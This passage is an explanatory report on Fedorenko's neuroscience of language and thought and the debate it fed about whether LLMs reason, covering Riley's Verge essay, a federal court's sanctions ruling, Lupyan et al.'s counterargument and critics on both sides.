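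According to Vankov and colleagues, the PNAS paper presented its results as a challenge to the view that human-like thinking needs a symbolic architecture, a system built to manipulate symbols by rules. Vankov and his co-authors think the study has no bearing on symbols, because a network might learn code-like processes that nobody built in. If networks can do this, the paper's challenge is compatible with the code-like picture of thought that Fedorenko gave Nautilus a year later. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models have developed symbolic processes of their own.

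### "Pretty much"

Quanta Magazine published its interview with Fedorenko on 5 December 2025, about two weeks after the MIT News article. When the interviewer said it almost sounded as if there were an LLM inside everyone's brain and asked if that was what she was saying, Fedorenko replied, "Pretty much." Her next sentence limited the comparison to "early LLMs", which she described as picking up the patterns of a language and the relations among its words. Because she places thinking outside the language network, her answer could be read without that limit as a statement that LLMs do not think.

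The article's harsher words come from its introduction, which calls an LLM an "unthinking machine" and "a mindless language processor", and from a later question, which describes ChatGPT as "something mindless". Fedorenko agreed that it was counterintuitive for people to produce language in this way, and said she had once expected otherwise. She neither repeated the word "mindless" nor objected to it. She described the network as "a glorified parser" and "a pretty shallow system", and said she did not want to call it dumb.

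By "shallow" she meant that the network processes the form of a sentence and the meanings of its words without checking them against what a person knows. Her example was Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Her group and others have evidence that the network responds as strongly to such sentences as to plausible ones. In her account, the network stores words, constructions and rules that act as pointers to meanings kept elsewhere in the brain. People use them to understand what others say and to put their own thoughts into words.

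So the comparison with early LLMs is limited even for language. A person's language network receives thoughts from other systems and puts them into words, while GPT-2 had no other system to receive them from. The network also works on "chunks of maybe eight to 10 words, max", but GPT-2 could take in several hundred words at once. In her view, the similarity is that both have learned which words go together and how.

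On this reading, "Pretty much" did not refer to reasoning models, and the interview is consistent with what she had said in November. Early LLMs resemble the language network and reason badly, while reasoning models, which have had further training, reason much better.

### From studying language to studying thought

Fedorenko makes the same division in *Reverse engineering us*, an episode of the podcast Click Here dated 10 April 2026. The host, Dina Temple-Raston, had visited the laboratory the previous fall, so Fedorenko's remarks probably date from around the time of her MIT News statement. In a machine-made transcript, which misspells her name, she says that early models "and even a lot of current LLMs" clearly "don't reason like humans". She then distinguishes large reasoning models by their training, which covers math and other reasoning problems "in addition to language".

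De Varda demonstrated a reasoning model for the program. It produced 264 tokens when asked for 25 minus 4, and its output for a longer sum with a division and a multiplication filled the screen. Temple-Raston called the tokens 264 "steps", but a token is only a word or part of one, and a single step may take dozens. A person answers 25 minus 4 almost at once, so 264 tokens looks like far too many. The correlation in the PNAS study doesn't capture this excess, because it can hold as long as the model uses even more tokens on harder sums.

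The boldest claims in the episode come from the program itself. The program promises "digital copies of the human mind" in its description, and Temple-Raston suggests that Fedorenko's discovery may have been about thinking as well as language. De Varda makes the more practical claim that researchers can record single units inside a model, or destroy some of them and see which abilities suffer, which they can rarely do in a person.

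Fedorenko had already called LLMs a "model organism" for the neuroscience of language. The abstract of her 2026 talk at the University of Michigan, *Neural Network Language Models as Models of Language Processing*, uses the more cautious phrase "candidate model organism". According to the abstract, the talk would also touch on how neural networks can help researchers study how language interacts with systems of thought. That fall she went further, telling the McGovern Institute that language, mathematical cognition and the understanding of other minds are all "pretty hard to do in a mouse or even a monkey". The institute presented AI models as the alternative. Reasoning models make it plausible to extend the approach beyond language, because a model that cannot do mathematics is of little use for studying how people do it.

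Her laboratory's largest recent result of this sort is still about language. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) describes a study that *Nature Neuroscience* published on 23 November 2026, with de Varda as lead author and Fedorenko as senior author. The researchers wanted to know whether the brains of people who speak different languages, such as Korean, Hindi and Spanish, process language in the same way. To compare sentences from these languages on a common scale, they used multilingual LLMs, which turn a sentence in any of their languages into a list of numbers. They then used those numbers to predict the brain's response to each sentence, much as in the 2021 study of GPT-2 and other models. They found signs of a shared process in speakers of 21 languages. "There is something fundamentally similar in how the brain communicates," Fedorenko said.

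This study uses the LLM as a measuring tool, and its result does not require the LLM to understand anything. A successful prediction can't justify Veerakone's statement that LLMs "interpret language much like the human brain", for the same reasons as in earlier studies of this kind.

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, thinks language models are good candidates for scientific tools, but that calling them cognitive models feeds hype. The university's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026) summarizes his objection to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had written that language models "serve as model systems". Mahowald is Fedorenko's co-author on formal and functional competence, and her term "model organism" is similar to that phrase. Resnik uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, the representations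 and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. He considers Futrell and Mahowald's claim plainly false of the physical parts, poorly motivated for the steps, and problematic even for what is computed.

This objection would not undermine the 21-language study, which needs models only as a tool. It is a bigger problem for the cost-of-thinking study. That study does not claim that people and models follow the same steps, but it does treat the match in cost as evidence about human reasoning, and Resnik's doubts extend to that more abstract level.

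### How far the models have come

Fedorenko's 2024 remark about thinking is badly out of date for the best models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, and Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

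Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Even with that guidance, Claude's reasoning was of a kind that Fedorenko says she had until recently thought was a long way off for neural networks.

A proof in pure mathematics does not resolve the questions that she and de Varda left open in 2025, such as whether models can solve problems that depend on unwritten knowledge of the world. Their method also cannot be used on problems this hard, because comparing the effort of models and people requires problems that ordinary volunteers can solve while someone times them.

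## How others used and disputed her claims about AI

On 25 November 2025, six days after Fedorenko said that reasoning models had changed her mind, The Verge published *Large language mistake*, an essay by Benjamin Riley, who founded the venture Cognitive Resonance. Riley used her research to argue that LLMs do not reason. A federal judge cited the essay a week later.

### Riley's argument

Riley was answering AI executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, who had said that superintelligence was in sight. He first argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, relying on the 2024 *Nature* article by Fedorenko and her co-authors and adding that babies explore and experiment before they can talk. He then says that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products are mainly LLMs, and that "at their core they really are models of language." He concludes that more language modeling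 will not produce intelligence like ours.

Riley cautiously concludes that there is "little reason to believe" that better modeling of language will lead to intelligence that equals or surpasses our own. He also says, more bluntly, that LLMs "emulate the communicative function of language" and do not carry out the "separate and distinct cognitive process of thinking and reasoning", however many data centers companies build. This second claim is about what existing systems do, so it needs evidence about those systems. Riley's evidence is about people, and he doesn't mention reasoning models.

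The Verge's subheading and other outlets' coverage were blunter than Riley's argument. According to the subheading, which beSpacific's *Large language mistake* reproduces, "the entire AI bubble is built on ignoring" the research. The discussion site Slashdot ran the story as *'AI Can't Think'*, and Futurism reported that, according to an expert, LLMs are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent". Riley considers the objection that computers, which beat people at chess by methods unlike ours, might also reach general intelligence in some unfamiliar way. He replies "Maybe!", but sees no obvious reason to expect it from training on text.

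### From human brains to language models

Riley shares Fedorenko's premise that people can reason without language, and the evidence for it is good, at least for adults. But the fact that some patients reason without language doesn't show that a machine, which learns differently, couldn't learn to reason from text.

Riley's argument has a second gap, because "model of language" can mean a system that learned from language or one whose internal computation deals only with language. Riley shows that LLMs learned from language, but the argument requires that they compute only with language. When a model has to predict what follows "4,817 times 236 equals", knowing which words tend to occur together helps little, while multiplying always gives the right answer. Training to predict text can therefore favor a network that multiplies, though experiments are needed to show whether a particular model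 has learned to do so. The networks inside LLMs are also not specialized for language before training. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) points out that the same design can classify images. By contrast, the brain areas that Fedorenko studies respond to little besides language.

Riley also argues, in a thought experiment, that people who lost the ability to speak could still think, fall in love and move about the world, but that if you take language away from an LLM, you are "left with literally nothing at all." In *The Larger Language Mistake*, an undated reply, the Substack writer rollofthedice2 calls this a tautology, since a brain without neural activity would have nothing left either. The comparison is also unequal, because a stroke that causes aphasia destroys part of a brain, while removing everything an LLM learned from text destroys the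 whole model. A fairer test would be to disable only the parts of the model that handle grammar and see whether it could still do arithmetic.

The essay ends with an argument that doesn't rely on neuroscience. Riley draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that great advances come when people grow dissatisfied with existing ways of describing the world. He says an AI system has no apparent reason to be dissatisfied with its data, so it can only remix what people already know and will remain "a dead-metaphor machine". rollofthedice2 replies that Einstein, Riley's example, drew heavily on Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré, and that such dissatisfaction comes from noticing where a theory fails. Riley's argument is also weaker for reasoning models. Training that rewards correct answers gives a model something like a reason to depart from its texts,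 because repeating a common mistake earns no reward.

### How far Fedorenko would agree

Fedorenko came closest to Riley's conclusion in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when she expressed doubt that language alone would produce a system that can think. Her doubt was about a research strategy. In the same conversation, she argued that text carries a great deal of information about the world, which put her closer to Riley's critics on the point that matters most to his argument.

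*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (2025), which Fedorenko co-wrote, is dated the day after the essay. In it, Casto, Ivanova and colleagues write that understanding language involves extracting the surface meaning of the words and also building rich mental models of the situation they describe. This gives Riley some support, because a system that did only what the brain's language network does would not fully understand what it read. It doesn't show whether an LLM is such a system.

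Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko's co-author on formal and functional competence, also claimed much less than Riley. When he told The New York Times that LLMs were falling short on reasoning, he was talking about the models of June 2024. His paper with Fedorenko had left open the possibility that later models might do better, which Riley's blunt version of the claim rules out.

### LeCun, Gopnik and a federal judge

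rollofthedice2 reports that Riley was delighted to have won praise from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known critics of LLMs, and from Alison Gopnik, a cognitive scientist who studies how children learn. Riley had drawn on both of them in the essay. He quoted Gopnik on how babies learn by experimenting, and he cited LeCun's departure from Meta to found a company as a sign that the industry was losing faith in LLMs. The company is developing "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world, remember and plan.

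LeCun makes a similar case in his own talks. He told an audience on 1 April 2026 that "AI sucks" and that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Fedorenko had also said, in 2022, that people mistake fluency for thought. LeCun goes further, saying that LLMs are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. To support this, he has to show what LLMs cannot do, because inferring intelligence from fluency could be a mistake even if the system happened to be intelligent.

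One unexpected reader of the essay was F. Kay Behm, a federal district judge in Michigan. In *Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*, decided on 2 December 2025, Michael Jarrus and his mother were representing themselves and had used ChatGPT for their objections, including one to a magistrate judge's warning about using AI. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025), they had left in the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2", which plainly came from the chatbot. Three of their citations were to real cases but misdescribed what the courts had held. The two had qualified for a waiver of court fees they could not afford, though Jarrus was paying about $20 a month for ChatGPT. Behm fined them $200 per citation, or $300 each.

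Behm cited Riley's essay when explaining why it did not help the plaintiffs that the cases were real. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, anyone who files a legal argument vouches that it rests on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A person who overstates a holding might be able to defend that by reasoning from the earlier case to the new one. Behm wrote that "an LLM does not reason in the way a litigant must", and quoted Riley's sentence about emulating the communicative function of language. Evans Legal's *Problems with "Chatbots"* reproduces the passage with its full citation, which is to The Verge, not to any work by Fedorenko.

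The fine didn't depend on whether ChatGPT can reason. Despite a warning, the plaintiffs had submitted false descriptions of cases without checking them. They would have been just as much at fault if ChatGPT reasoned well and had made a mistake. The essay gave Behm convenient wording, but she had held a similar view before it existed. In *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA* (2025), decided that July, she told lawyers that chatbots are LLMs and "not a true 'artificial intelligence'".

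The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) congratulated Riley on the citation. In January 2026, Mealey's *Judge Won't Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs' Misuse Of AI* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Flint, Michigan, had refused to reconsider $600 in sanctions against a mother and son, details that match this case. Evans Legal went further, telling readers that such systems "are not capable of doing any legal reasoning" and that better legal products cannot fix this. The *Nature* article that started this line of citation had reported experiments on people.

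### The case that language teaches thought

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and two colleagues suggest that learning language is part of what makes a machine, or a person, intelligent in a human way. They think researchers have had the relation between language and intelligence backward, because AI researchers long treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent machine would solve.

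They give two reasons. Words are compact, which makes abstract things easier to represent and reason about. A vocabulary is also built up over many generations, so anyone who learns it gets thousands of distinctions that other people have already worked out. Their main example is number words, which almost anyone can learn but hardly anyone could invent. People who lack these words struggle with exact quantities, even if everyone around them can count.

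The same features would help a machine. A model can learn from simple word statistics that "morning" often follows "Good", but text also includes recipes, scientific findings and accounts of how people feel. Lupyan et al. argue that to predict all of it well, a powerful enough network has to learn much of the structure that produced the text, which they call "the world through human eyes". They cite studies in which LLMs picked up relations between perceptions, and between causes and effects, that some researchers had thought impossible to learn from language alone. LLMs also acquired abilities that were supposed to come before language, such as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

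This directly answers Riley's argument, although the paper does not discuss him. If text contains a compressed model of the world, a model of language can also be a model of much else. But Lupyan et al. have not shown that language in particular is responsible. They say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using wordless versions of the same tasks. They predict that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Without that comparison, text may have worked only because it was the largest and most varied material that developers had.

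They also cite the philosopher Daniel Rothschild, who argued in a 2025 paper that the success of LLMs at drawing inferences supports a large role for language in thought. He says language encodes things so abstractly and efficiently that inference becomes manageable for a computer. That could be true of machines but not of people, whose brains might get the same benefit from an inner code that is not a spoken language. Fedorenko described roughly this picture to Nautilus.

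Lupyan et al. do think it is true of people, and they criticize Fedorenko's inference from separate brain areas to separate functions. They compare thinking to vision, which nobody considers a linguistic process, even though hearing a word can make people notice an object they would otherwise have missed. So one system can depend on another for help even when a scan shows them to be distinct. In their view, processes such as parsing syntax become specialized with practice, but this doesn't make the rest of thinking independent of language.

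Their evidence comes from several kinds of study. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others believe. Some people with aphasia do poorly on puzzles without words, or cannot see that cherries and bricks are alike in color. Healthy people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and learn rules less well while doing a task that interferes with their use of language.

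The last finding seems to conflict with that of Kean and colleagues, whose two patients had almost no grammar left and still discovered most of the rules in a number game. The results are compatible if language is useful for finding rules but not necessary. A healthy person who normally uses words may do worse when suddenly deprived of them, while the patients had had years to find other methods. Lupyan and his co-authors also overstate the view they oppose. They say that Fedorenko and her colleagues consider the role of language "strictly communicative", but Fedorenko and her colleagues used "primarily" in the title of their *Nature* article and accepted there that words can make some tasks easier.

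For the question about AI, the studies of children matter more than the studies of aphasia. Patients who lose language in middle age keep what they learned through it over several decades. An LLM starts with no knowledge and learns from text, so it is more like a child acquiring concepts than an adult who has lost the words for them. Lupyan et al. note that people with aphasia have no marked difficulty in understanding other minds, but deaf children without language do. They suggest that language helps to build this ability. Fedorenko and Lupyan could both be right, because her claim is about what adult brains do and his is about what a learner can get from language.

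### What text leaves out

rollofthedice2 accepts the *Nature* article and argues that Riley misread it. The article concludes that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection has to resemble what it reflects. If language carries the structure of thought, a system that processes language can work with that structure, wherever the human brain happens to do its reasoning. Separate brain areas do not mean that the information in language is separate from the information in thought.

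The article doesn't describe language as empty of thought, but the word "reflects" is too weak to support this argument. Fedorenko and her co-authors used it to say whether thought or language came first, and their evidence about efficiency shows that languages suit speakers and listeners. That evidence also gives Riley some support. An efficient speaker leaves out whatever the listener already knows, so text may contain the least information about the common knowledge that a machine lacks. How serious this is depends on how often other texts supply that knowledge, as manuals for beginners do.

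At the end of the Substack reply, its author describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a well-known parody of a research paper in which "chicken" replaces every content word. The model inferred from the numbers and diagrams that the original was probably about image or video compression. People have joked about this paper online for years, so the model's training data may have included discussion of it, which would make the inference less impressive.

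Riley replied to his critics in a Substack post, which rollofthedice2 quotes. He answers the claim that writing encodes thought by pointing to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bike, playing an instrument or solving a jigsaw puzzle. He concludes that written language is an "expansive yet ultimately limited database of knowledge". rollofthedice2 responds that a detailed enough description of cycling lets a reader infer what cycling involves, even if it cannot convey what cycling feels like.

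Neither of them fully answers the other's point. Riley is right that text leaves out some skills, since someone who has read everything about cycling will still fall off on the first try. But he was arguing about reasoning and scientific discovery, and much of mathematics, law and theoretical science exists in writing because people had to explain it to one another. Tacit knowledge is a better reason to doubt that an LLM could control a robot than to doubt that it could prove a theorem.

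Riley also argues that human cognition is the best baseline for judging AI because intelligence is such a fuzzy concept, and that artificial neural networks began as attempts to model human cognition. Both points are reasonable, but using human cognition as a baseline doesn't limit how a machine can become intelligent.

In the end he defends a much smaller claim, that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots". Few people would dispute that, and a system can reason without being omniscient. The larger claim, that LLMs do not reason no matter how much computing power they have, is hard to maintain given how well reasoning models now do at mathematics. It is harder to say whether text alone would have been enough, because developers also began rewarding models for correct answers.
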